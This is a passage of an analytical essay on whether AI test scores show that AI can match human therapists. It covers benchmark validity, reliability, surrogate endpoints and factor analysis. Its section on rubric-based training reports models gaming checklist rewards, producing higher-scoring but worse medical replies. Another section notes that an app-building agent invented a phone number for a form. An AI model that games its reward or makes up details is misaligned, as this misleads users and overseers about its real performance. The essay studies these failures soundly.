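Examiners also assume that someone who can answer advanced questions knows the basics. Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that human understanding usually builds smoothly from beginner to expert, while AI's abilities are "jagged". Models that could solve research-level mathematics problems have also wrongly ranked 9.11 as larger than 9.9.

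The best-known dispute about such exams began in 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that a lawyer's job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day. Such exams stress subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and neglect practical skills that are harder to test. Compared with practising lawyers, GPT-4 did particularly badly on the essays. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, one critic said this suggested that language models struggle with the tasks closest to a lawyer's daily work.

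Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that GPT-4 had memorised some test questions, so they gave it easy problems from a programming contest site. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. It regularly solved problems published before September 5 of that year, but none published after September 12.

Researchers can rule out memorised answers by using fresh questions, and can test directly for abilities that exams assume, such as remembering an earlier session. Until they do, a machine's pass is weaker evidence of expertise than a person's. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, go further and argue that for AI an exam measures only performance on the exam itself, and so gives no evidence of wider ability. Their own example counts against this. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, 41% of them in mathematics. The best score rose from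 8% in early 2025 to 38.3% by January 2026. Riemer and Peter attribute the rise to models getting better at that kind of question. But within the year, AI was proving famous open problems in mathematics, so the rising scores had been a sign of ability beyond the exam, at least in that subject.

### Benchmarks of "general" ability

Researchers can avoid some of these assumptions by designing tests for machines. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that such tests still can't measure general ability. They compare the tests to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the world, but its rooms are arbitrary and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

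GLUE, a benchmark of "general language understanding", began in a similarly haphazard way. Its creators collected 30 proposals by informally surveying colleagues and rejected many for practical reasons such as licensing problems. The eight or nine tasks they kept all involved classifying single sentences or pairs of sentences. ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, was meant to cover the whole world of objects, but 45% of its images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

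Raji and colleagues say that adding more tasks to a benchmark like GLUE would not help, because no dataset can contain everything. But pollsters can estimate the views of millions of voters from a random sample of a thousand. The more serious problem is that nobody chose GLUE's tasks to represent the ways people use language. A therapy benchmark could do better by sampling moments from recordings of real sessions, including dull and confusing ones. Raji and colleagues still want researchers to use benchmarks, but for specific, well-defined tasks.

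They also point out that a score good enough for one task may be too low for another. They quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, while someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or more. In therapy, a system that responds well to 95% of clients' everyday worries could be useful, but one that recognises 95% of suicidal crises would miss one in twenty.

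### Capability and reliability

Average scores also give little information about how a system fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this separately, by testing whether an AI agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, still works after small changes such as a reworded request, can predict when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious harm when it does.

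One of their measures, outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. Suppose one agent always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest. Its outcome consistency is 1, the maximum. A second agent succeeds half the time on every task, so its outcome consistency is 0. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but only the first lets users learn which tasks they can trust it with.

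Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that reliability was the main obstacle to building agents, and that teams dealt with this by limiting what their agents could do without a person.

Small failure rates compound over a course of therapy. If a chatbot handles 95% of sessions acceptably and its failures are independent, a client has a 44% chance (0.95^16) of completing 16 sessions without a bad one. Human therapists have bad sessions too, so the comparison depends on how often they do and how bad those sessions are.

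Better models will close part of this gap. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on average must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.81, and one that succeeds 99% of the time must have at least 0.96. But even an agent that fails 1% of the time may fail without warning and when the stakes are highest. A high average is therefore evidence of ability, but only weak evidence that it is safe to leave a client alone with the system.

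### An argument that machines can never do it

None of these arguments rules out expert parity. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, is mathematically impossible. If they are right, the probability of such AI is zero, and no test result can raise it.

Their argument depends on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% a round. But a player who starts with $100, wins once and loses once has $90, and over many rounds almost everyone's money shrinks towards zero.

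Landgrebe and Smith argue that human minds and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so they keep producing situations that past data don't represent. Machine learning theory guarantees good performance only when new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no machine can learn to handle the open-ended situations of life, although human brains respond to new situations without preparation.

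Landgrebe and Smith also answer two standard objections. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. They reply that training may never find the right network, and that human behaviour may not follow a fixed function. The second is that a computer could in principle simulate a brain, since brains are physical. They reply that nobody could measure the starting state of the brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles.

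Both replies are reasonable, but they don't fill the main gap in the argument. When conditions change, the theory no longer guarantees success, but it doesn't rule it out. People also learn from a past that doesn't fully represent the future, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is a physical system. We have to test whether a machine can do the same.

They do make the testable prediction that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this was already false by the paper's date, October 9, 2026. OpenAI had released its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in September, and no training text could have contained a solution nobody had found.

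Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has fixed rules, while a conversation creates new contexts and its participants' intentions keep shifting. Mathematical proofs don't refute this narrower claim. But most of the paper's empirical evidence concerns flawed benchmarks, and they concede that such flaws don't show that general intelligence is impossible. They also acknowledge that models still perform measurably, though more modestly, on tests designed to prevent memorisation.

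Even if the argument about general intelligence is right, AI might still match therapists on a stated measure such as average PHQ-9 scores. Unguided CBT programs have helped some people without anything close to a model of the human mind. Non-ergodicity is a more serious concern for individual clients, whose progress may be very different from the average and whose worst week may be unlike anything in the training data.

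## The case for trusting only direct tests of the job

Optimists and sceptics both reason from test scores but disagree about how much weight to give them. A third view, common among people who run clinical trials or study AI evaluation, is that scores can help developers choose which systems to try next, but only measuring the real outcome can show that AI matches human experts. For therapy, that means treating clients and measuring whether they recover as well as a therapist's clients do. People who hold this view may expect AI to succeed or to fail. Their caution comes from psychological testing, where researchers have found it hard to establish what a test measures, and from drug trials, where an encouraging early sign has sometimes led doctors to give patients a harmful treatment.

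### What a test measures

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out the idea of construct validity. Some tests only have to predict an outcome. An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle doesn't care about blocks, and the puzzle is a good test if high scorers turn out to be good workers. Other tests sample the work itself, and they are good if the sample covers the work properly. Researchers need construct validity when they want to measure a quality, such as anxiety, that no single outcome or set of tasks fully defines.

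Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they learn that they have failed an exam. That correlation justifies using the test to predict sweating. But a researcher who calls it a test of anxiety has to rule out other explanations for the correlation, such as academic ambition. The researcher's case depends on the whole pattern of results, and would be stronger if high scorers also seemed tense to people who know them and if scores were unrelated to career aims.

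"Empathy" and "clinical reasoning" are qualities of this kind, so a benchmark named after one of them needs similar support. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often LLM benchmarks have that support. They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and an LLM reduced these to 522, and 29 experts then selected and reviewed 445 that introduced a benchmark.

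Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what its developers said it did. Most (78.2%) defined the ability in question, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2% took material from human exams or other existing sources. Such material can have hidden limits. For example, a mathematics contest that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how the model will do with larger numbers. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Just 32.4% included a comparison with people, and without one a score can't show whether a model matches them.

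The audit left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those published in specialist journals, where many clinical ones appear. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A benchmark can also predict well even if its developers never checked whether it does.

One way to check whether benchmarks measure what their labels say is to see whether those with the same label rank models similarly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that the scoring format (multiple choice, exact match or grading by an LLM) predicted similar rankings better than the subject did (coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14). Benchmarks graded by an LLM tended to rank models similarly whatever their subject. A therapy benchmark that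 used an LLM to grade empathy might therefore partly measure how well a model writes for LLM graders.

Desai and colleagues also looked at BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. Its accuracy score correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A typical question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, a 2025 paper, raises a similar concern in a field closer to therapy. It compared popular medical benchmarks with real clinical data and found significant gaps.

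### Irregular heartbeats and the CAST trial

Medical researchers have long faced a related problem with surrogate measures, which are easy to take and stand in for the result people care about, as blood pressure does for strokes. Surrogates make trials shorter and cheaper. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

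The best-known failure concerns irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed them. Three of these drugs were eventually taken by more than 200,000 people a year in the United States, according to *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996), although no trial had shown that they prevented deaths. Mike Lauer, then a deputy director at the US National Institutes of Health, recalls in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that many doctors thought such a trial would be unethical because the benefit seemed so obvious.

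The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) went ahead anyway. Its investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those whose irregular heartbeats the drugs suppressed, so by the standard doctors were using, the treatment had already worked for everyone in the comparison. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Patients taking the drugs were about 2.5 times as likely to die, and the investigators stopped giving patients the two drugs.

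That same year, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989) that a surrogate is valid only if it captures the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome. Once we know how a patient's surrogate measure has changed over time, we should be able to predict the patient's risk equally well without knowing which treatment they had. Irregular heartbeats fail this test. They predicted death, but patients on the drugs had fewer of them and died more often, so the drugs must have affected survival in some other way.

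If we used session ratings as a surrogate in therapy, Prentice's criterion would require two clients with equally rated sessions to have the same prospects, even if one saw a therapist and the other used a chatbot. Their prospects would differ if, for example, clients do their homework partly because they don't want to let a person down. Even among human therapists, rated competence is only weakly linked to outcomes. A benchmark score is a more distant stand-in than a session rating, because researchers obtain it before any client has used the system.

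Fleming and DeMets describe several ways surrogates fail, and consider unintended effects of the treatment the most important. For example, a therapy chatbot might make clients feel understood, which would raise their alliance scores, but also replace evenings with friends, which would keep them depressed.

A surrogate can also work for one treatment and fail for another. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, which cut cholesterol by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%. But deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality by 1%. In a later trial, simvastatin cut cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* notes that proposed surrogates usually predict which patients will do well, but less often predict which treatment will help more. This fits the sceptics' point that licensing exams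 may rank human candidates well but are weaker evidence about a machine.

Fleming and DeMets still find surrogates useful in phase 2 trials, which help researchers decide whether a treatment is promising enough for a large study. In the large phase 3 trial, they want researchers to measure the true outcome, except in the rare cases where the surrogate has been rigorously validated. If we treat benchmarks the same way, they can help us choose which chatbots to test on clients, but they can't replace those tests.

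### How much a pass should change a forecast

Forecasters don't need proof, so they can reasonably ask how far a good score should move their estimate. As in the earlier example of a written exam, that depends on how often inadequate systems pass. Suppose they give a new system a 30% chance of matching therapists, and it then passes a test that 95% of matching systems would pass. If 70% of inadequate systems would pass too, then out of 1,000 systems like this one, 285 would match therapists and pass, while 490 would pass without matching them. A pass raises the chance to 285 ÷ 775, or about 37%. If only 20% of inadequate systems would pass, that 490 would fall to 140, and the chance would rise to 285 ÷ 425, or about 67%.

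Failing the easier test would be more informative than passing it, because a failure would lower the chance of a match from 30% to about 7%. An easy test can therefore help screen out weak systems, even though a pass means little.

Forecasters could also combine several tests. To reach 90% from the same starting point, a system would have to pass two tests of the harder kind or ten of the easier kind. But this assumes that the tests' errors are independent. The results of Desai and colleagues suggest that if ten benchmarks share a scoring format, an inadequate system that passes one will often pass the others, so ten passes may provide little more evidence than one.

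Forecasters don't know whether 70% or 20% is closer to the truth for a given therapy benchmark. To find out, researchers would have to run the benchmark on systems whose results with clients they already know, including some that did badly. So even people who prefer to forecast from scores need direct tests to learn how well the scores predict those results.

### Open-world evaluations

AI researchers have begun to use more realistic tests of their own. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which researchers give an AI agent a long, messy task, usually in the real world. They run one task or a few instead of hundreds. They step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are testing, and they read its logs closely instead of relying on a single score.

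Kapoor and colleagues think benchmarks can overstate ability because any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on. For instance, a model that always guesses will do better on multiple-choice medical questions, but guessing is harmful when a doctor relies on the answer.

They also give reasons why benchmarks can understate ability. An agent may fail because of a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out), a usage limit or a clumsy interface, when it could have done the task itself. Some tasks also cost too much to include. One experiment, in which Claude agents built a compiler, cost about $20,000, and nobody can spend that much on each of several hundred benchmark tasks. Finally, a benchmark reports average performance, but someone who wants early warning needs to know what a system can do at its best, with a generous budget and some human help. A therapy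 benchmark that grades isolated replies might underrate a system that would do much better with notes from earlier sessions.

For their first test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to intervene five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of its login details. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and checking on Apple's review cost about $975.

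The logs also showed problems that a pass-or-fail score would have hidden. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, although it had asked for help with the login details. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers may be unable to reproduce such tests exactly, and that a single success shows what an agent can do but not how often it will do it. Researchers could have an agent treat a few consenting clients for several months under a clinician's supervision, and they would probably learn more from the transcripts than from another exam. But a few successes would not show that the agent matches human therapists, because that depends on its typical results. Deciding when to intervene would also be harder in therapy. Researchers can reasonably help an agent past a CAPTCHA because solving it is not part of making an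 app, but if the clinician takes over in a suicidal crisis, one of the hardest parts of the job goes untested.

### Too late and out of date

The main objection to relying on direct tests is that they are slow. At METR's doubling time of about 131 days, time horizons would grow nearly 50-fold during a two-year trial, so the published result would describe a system that few people still used. The product may also have been withdrawn by then. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* describes how Woebot, a pioneering therapy chatbot with scripted dialogue, shut down in 2025 as developers moved to LLMs. Trials of Woebot therefore tested a kind of program that developers are abandoning.

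In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychologist Robert Levenson wants researchers to test AI tools much as they test drugs, first for safety, then for whether they work, and finally for how they work. The law professor Hank Greely wants some published research before anyone tries a new method, but fears that the tools change too quickly for researchers to gather enough evidence before clinical use. He therefore wants rigorous monitoring of tools in use, ideally independent of the companies that sell them. Monitoring keeps up with new versions and can catch serious harm, but it is much weaker evidence that AI matches human therapists, because without a comparison group nobody can tell how many clients would have improved anyway.

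Trials can also become faster. Lauer suggests running them through existing patient databases, which makes it cheaper to measure real outcomes. Mental health services already keep some of the necessary records. Alison Darcy, who founded Woebot, cites a study of outcomes for more than 300,000 patients in the British health service's talking therapy programme. Such a service could randomly assign willing patients to a therapist or the current version of a chatbot, and add new versions as they came out. Patients would still need months to recover, but researchers wouldn't have to set up a new trial for each version.

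An old result also keeps some value. If a chatbot matched therapists in treating mild depression, its more capable successor probably would too. This inference could be wrong, because the successor may be more sycophantic, but the old result is still much more direct evidence than an exam score of how well the successor would treat patients.

Direct tests have limits too, since each covers particular patients and a particular treatment. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied CAST's findings, which came from heart attack survivors, to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there were no direct data. A trial of one chatbot could mislead people about other chatbots in the same way.

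None of these replies fully answers the objection about forecasting. A health service deciding today how many therapists to train for 2032 can't wait for trials of systems that don't exist yet. It has to use test scores, and direct tests help by showing which scores have predicted clients' results in the past. Cronbach and Meehl describe how the thermometer earned people's trust. At first people could judge it only by whether it agreed with touch. They came to trust it over touch because it was more consistent and fitted a growing theory of heat. A therapy benchmark could earn similar trust, but its scores would first have to agree with clients' results across many systems, including ones that failed.

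## Is AI ability one general capability or many separate skills?

A health service that uses AI test scores to plan needs to know whether success at one kind of work predicts success at another. If a single capability drives all of a model's scores, a system that gets better at coding and physics should also get better at therapy. If models have many separate skills, developers could improve some for years while others barely improve. Researchers investigate this by comparing the scores of many models across many tests, because a single capability should put the same models ahead on every test.

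### How factor analysis works

Psychologists have studied this question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Their main tool is factor analysis, which tests whether a few hidden variables, called factors, can explain the correlations between test scores. The table gives invented scores for five models on three tests.

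| Model | Mathematics | Law | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| D | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| E | 50 | 70 | 60 |

The first step is to calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Mathematics correlates at 0.8 with both law and coding, and law correlates at 0.7 with coding. If one hidden ability affects all three tests and nothing else connects them, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, where a test's loading is its correlation with the hidden ability. Loadings of 0.956 for mathematics and 0.837 for the other two reproduce all three correlations. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the ability explains, which is 91% for mathematics and 70% for law and coding, or 77% on average. A factor like this, with high loadings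 on every test, is called a general factor.

Three tests are too few to show that the one-factor explanation is right, because researchers can usually find three loadings that fit the three correlations. Twelve tests have 66 correlations but only twelve loadings, so a single factor can fail to fit, and researchers then try adding more factors.

A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, including variance unique to one test, so its percentages tend to be higher. In the example, the first component captures 84%. Neither method shows why scores are correlated. A general factor may reflect one ability or several abilities that developers improve at the same time.

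### Results from older models

An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks: comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next words of a text. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, but the three factors described the scores better than one factor did, and together explained 82% of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse, so improving one ability may weaken another. However, the sample was small for this method, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly.

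*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports a strong general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people across a wide range of mental tests. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac warn that their tests were more alike than those in a full human test battery, which may have inflated the result. But even on verbal tests alone, people's scores correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

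Their correlations also show that a test's subject can be a poor guide to what it measures. Scores on health knowledge correlated at 0.98 with scores on law and ethics, while scores on two sets of elementary mathematics questions correlated at 0.35, the lowest figure in the study. The mathematics sets had only 51 and 41 questions, so chance errors probably explain part of the difference.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. Across 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and larger models scored higher on it. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each score, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

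That is still about as high as the correlation between mental tests in people, so size can't be the whole explanation. In Kearns's preferred analysis, the dominant factor splits into three, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. This analysis both includes model size and allows for an S-shaped relationship between ability and score. But the S-shape alone had already produced shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so adding size barely changed them. And if larger models get better at everything, a factor that reflects size is still useful to a forecaster.

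### Zhu's test of current models

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, repeated this kind of analysis on much newer systems, fixing the hypotheses and thresholds in advance. The scores came from a public leaderboard on July 6, 2026, and covered 421 model configurations (the same model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two) and twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic, imitate paid work. They include GDPval, which compares models' output on professional tasks. The other eight test things like scientific knowledge, physics, coding and following instructions. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

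Every pair of benchmarks ranked the models similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. This largely follows from the correlations, since twelve tests that all correlated at exactly 0.79 would give a first component of 81%. The first component was five times as large as random data would produce, and the second was smaller than random data would produce, so the standard rule keeps only one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar result, with one factor accounting for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

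Zhu then examined how much of this agreement was a time trend. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the first factor. After Zhu subtracted the part of each score that release date predicted, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. (These shares come from a version with three factors, because a single factor would hold 100% by definition.)

The fall of 14.9 points was just short of the 15 points that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a large date effect. This near miss matters little, because the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, and Zhu had based the threshold on a misreading of Kearns. With only one configuration per model, the fall was 24.1 points. A large general factor remains in both analyses, but we don't know precisely how much of it is due to the date effect.

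The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. This supports extrapolating from tests, because it suggests that the models that are good at exam questions are mostly the same ones that are good at work-like tasks. But when Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from the other eleven, three factors explained slightly more of the variance (80.8%) than a single index, the simple average of the other scores (77.1%). The single index did better when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although these fitted the data worse.

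The extra factors also helped predict the eight other benchmarks, so they aren't evidence of a skill specific to paid work. Because the other three economic benchmarks were always among the predictors, the result doesn't show how well exam-like tests alone would predict work-like ones.

None of the twelve benchmarks measures treatment of a person. In the two that come closest, the model talks with a simulated customer and is scored on whether a database ends up in the right state. When Zhu grouped the twelve by similarity, only two benchmarks stood apart from the rest, and one of them was τ²-Bench, which is one of these conversational tests. The other conversational test did not, so this is at most a hint that dealing with people requires a separate skill. To find out whether therapy would group with the other benchmarks, researchers would need to add clients' results for dozens of models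 as a thirteenth measure.

### Skills that rise together over time

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks in its collection. It warns that including models released years apart raises such correlations, because those models will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Release date alone can make test scores correlate. As a rough example, suppose it explains half the variance on each of twelve tests, and the remaining variance is unrelated across tests. Every pair of tests would then correlate at 0.5, and the first component would hold 54% of the variance, even though among models of the same age, a high score on one test would not predict a high score on another. Zhu's figures of 0.79 and 79.4% are well above these, so the benchmarks probably share something besides newer models' general advantage.

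Forecasters can't discard the time trend, because they want to know whether skill at therapy will rise with everything else. That depends on what causes the trend. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds, but models would get better at therapy without being trained for it only in the deep one.

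The essay finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much smaller component. Anthropic's Claude models were better at using computers and tools than their general level predicted, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models' mathematics had not kept up. The weakness in mathematics didn't last. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis by late November 2026. This improvement fits either world, because Anthropic may have trained Claude heavily on mathematics in the meantime.

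Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that broad competence does not require a single underlying "intelligence". They show that models that do better on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, do not always give the replies people prefer on the voting site LMArena. Their evidence is charts of a limited set of models, and they do not measure how weak the relationship is. The comparison still matters for therapy, because therapy has more in common with conversation than with puzzles.

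### Better than other models, or as good as a therapist?

Even a perfect correlation shows only which models are better than others. Suppose the five models in the first table also conduct therapy sessions and score 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 out of 66 on the CTRS. Their therapy scores correlate perfectly with their mathematics scores, yet all five are far below the usual competence threshold of 40. If we add 30 points to each therapy score, all five pass, but the correlation stays the same. To compare AI with therapists, researchers need therapists' scores on the same measure.

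An index that combines benchmarks can show that one model is ahead of another, but not that AI has covered, for example, two-thirds of the distance to a competent therapist. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and benchmarks on a single scale, using a method that Epoch AI uses for its capabilities index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares that index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. The statistical model's assumptions determine the size of each step.

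Predictions of how models will rank are also weaker when the models are of similar age. A 2026 model will almost certainly be better at therapy than a 2022 model, but a clinic has to choose between current models, whose general ability differs much less.

### Why progress is faster where answers can be checked

If developers have to work on skills separately, the skills that are easiest to train should improve first. Reinforcement learning gives mathematics and coding a large advantage. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that developers don't have to show a model how to solve a problem if a program can check the answer.

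AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make it easy to train AI on a task in this way. The table applies them to a formal proof in Lean and a course of therapy for depression.

| Property | Formal proof | Course of therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good result is | Yes | Partly, since clients and therapists may want different things |
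| Checking is fast | Usually | No, it takes weeks or months |
| Many attempts can be checked at once | Yes, cheaply | Only with many willing clients |
| The check has little noise | Yes | No, clients also improve or get worse for other reasons |
| Results can be graded | Pass or fail on each attempt | Yes, for example with the PHQ-9 |

Therapy does better only on the last property. Wei predicts that AI will have a "jagged edge" and be much more capable at tasks that are easy to check. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which is easy to propose but takes years to test.

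A model can get feedback on far more single replies than full courses of therapy. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small model had about 61,000 replies graded in roughly three hours on one machine. At twelve sessions each, 61,000 courses of therapy would take more than 730,000 sessions.

A model can also attempt the same mathematics problem many times, but it can't treat the same client repeatedly from the same starting point to find the best approach. A final PHQ-9 score doesn't show which of the therapist's thousands of sentences helped. Because therapy is confidential, developers can't easily collect recordings, even where therapists make them. Session ratings and simulated patients give faster feedback, but they are only surrogate measures.

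### Whether the gains spread

This advantage would matter less if skills learned on checkable tasks spread to other kinds of work. Yin and colleagues tested this by training copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy solved mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another replied to open-ended chat prompts, and a reward model, a network trained to predict people's preferences, scored its replies. The table shows the percentage of mathematics and coding problems each copy solved, and how often an LLM judge preferred its conversational replies to a reference model's.

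| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics with checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Mathematics training improved conversation a great deal, but only to about half the level that chat training reached. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored 30.3, so adding more of them didn't close the gap. Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, so developers may not need checkable answers to improve reasoning.

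These models were small and wrote single replies. The untrained model was so poor at conversation that almost any practice at answering questions might have helped it. People may also prefer replies that flatter them.

Earlier experiments had mixed results. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training helped models solve puzzles but often made their coding worse, the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), training in other fields helped with mathematics, coding and science, but did little for logic, simulation and questions about tables, which are less common in models' original training text. Therapy may fall between these two groups, because the internet has plenty of writing about therapy but few transcripts of complete treatments.

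Developers can also try to create a checkable reward where none exists by writing a checklist of what a good reply should contain and having an LLM judge award points for each item. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys this work and describes several cases where it extended reinforcement learning to open-ended questions. In medicine, *ConRub-Med* (2026) used checklists for 5,166 prompts and scored 38.98 on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, compared with 37.30 for a rival system trained on 28,000 examples. But HealthBench also grades replies against checklists, so a high score may partly reflect skill at satisfying them.

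*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this problem in medical consultations. A model trained on checklist totals covered more of the items, but its replies were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by physicians' criteria it had not trained on. One reply didn't tell the user to call 911 until more than 2,000 characters in. Adding up points lets a model make up for missing the most important thing with advice nobody asked for. Grouping the same items so that a reply had to satisfy them together recovered about a third of the loss.

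A better judge isn't enough to solve the problem either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models still exploit a checklist that leaves out important kinds of failure, and that their scores rise mostly on items that reward including something.

A developer who trained a therapy chatbot on CTRS ratings would face the same difficulty, because the CTRS total is also a sum of item scores. A session that scores 4 on ten items and 0 on the eleventh reaches the competence threshold of 40, even if the eleventh is collaboration with the client. The chatbot's training would consist almost entirely of thousands of attempts to raise this total, a kind of practice few human therapists have had.

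## Do high test scores carry over to whole professional jobs?

A system might do well on a test and badly at the job because it was trained towards the score, or because most tests leave out much of the job. Zhu's correlations show which models are ahead, but not how much of a professional's work any of them can do. Since September 2025, researchers have released several tests that cover more of the work, ranging from a single well-explained assignment to a complete commission.

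### How much of the work a test includes

OpenAI's GDPval (September 2025) tests models on assignments from many professions. The prompt supplies all the context, and experts from the relevant industry compare the model's work with a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes models as already near human parity on tasks of this kind, such as writing, web search and administration.

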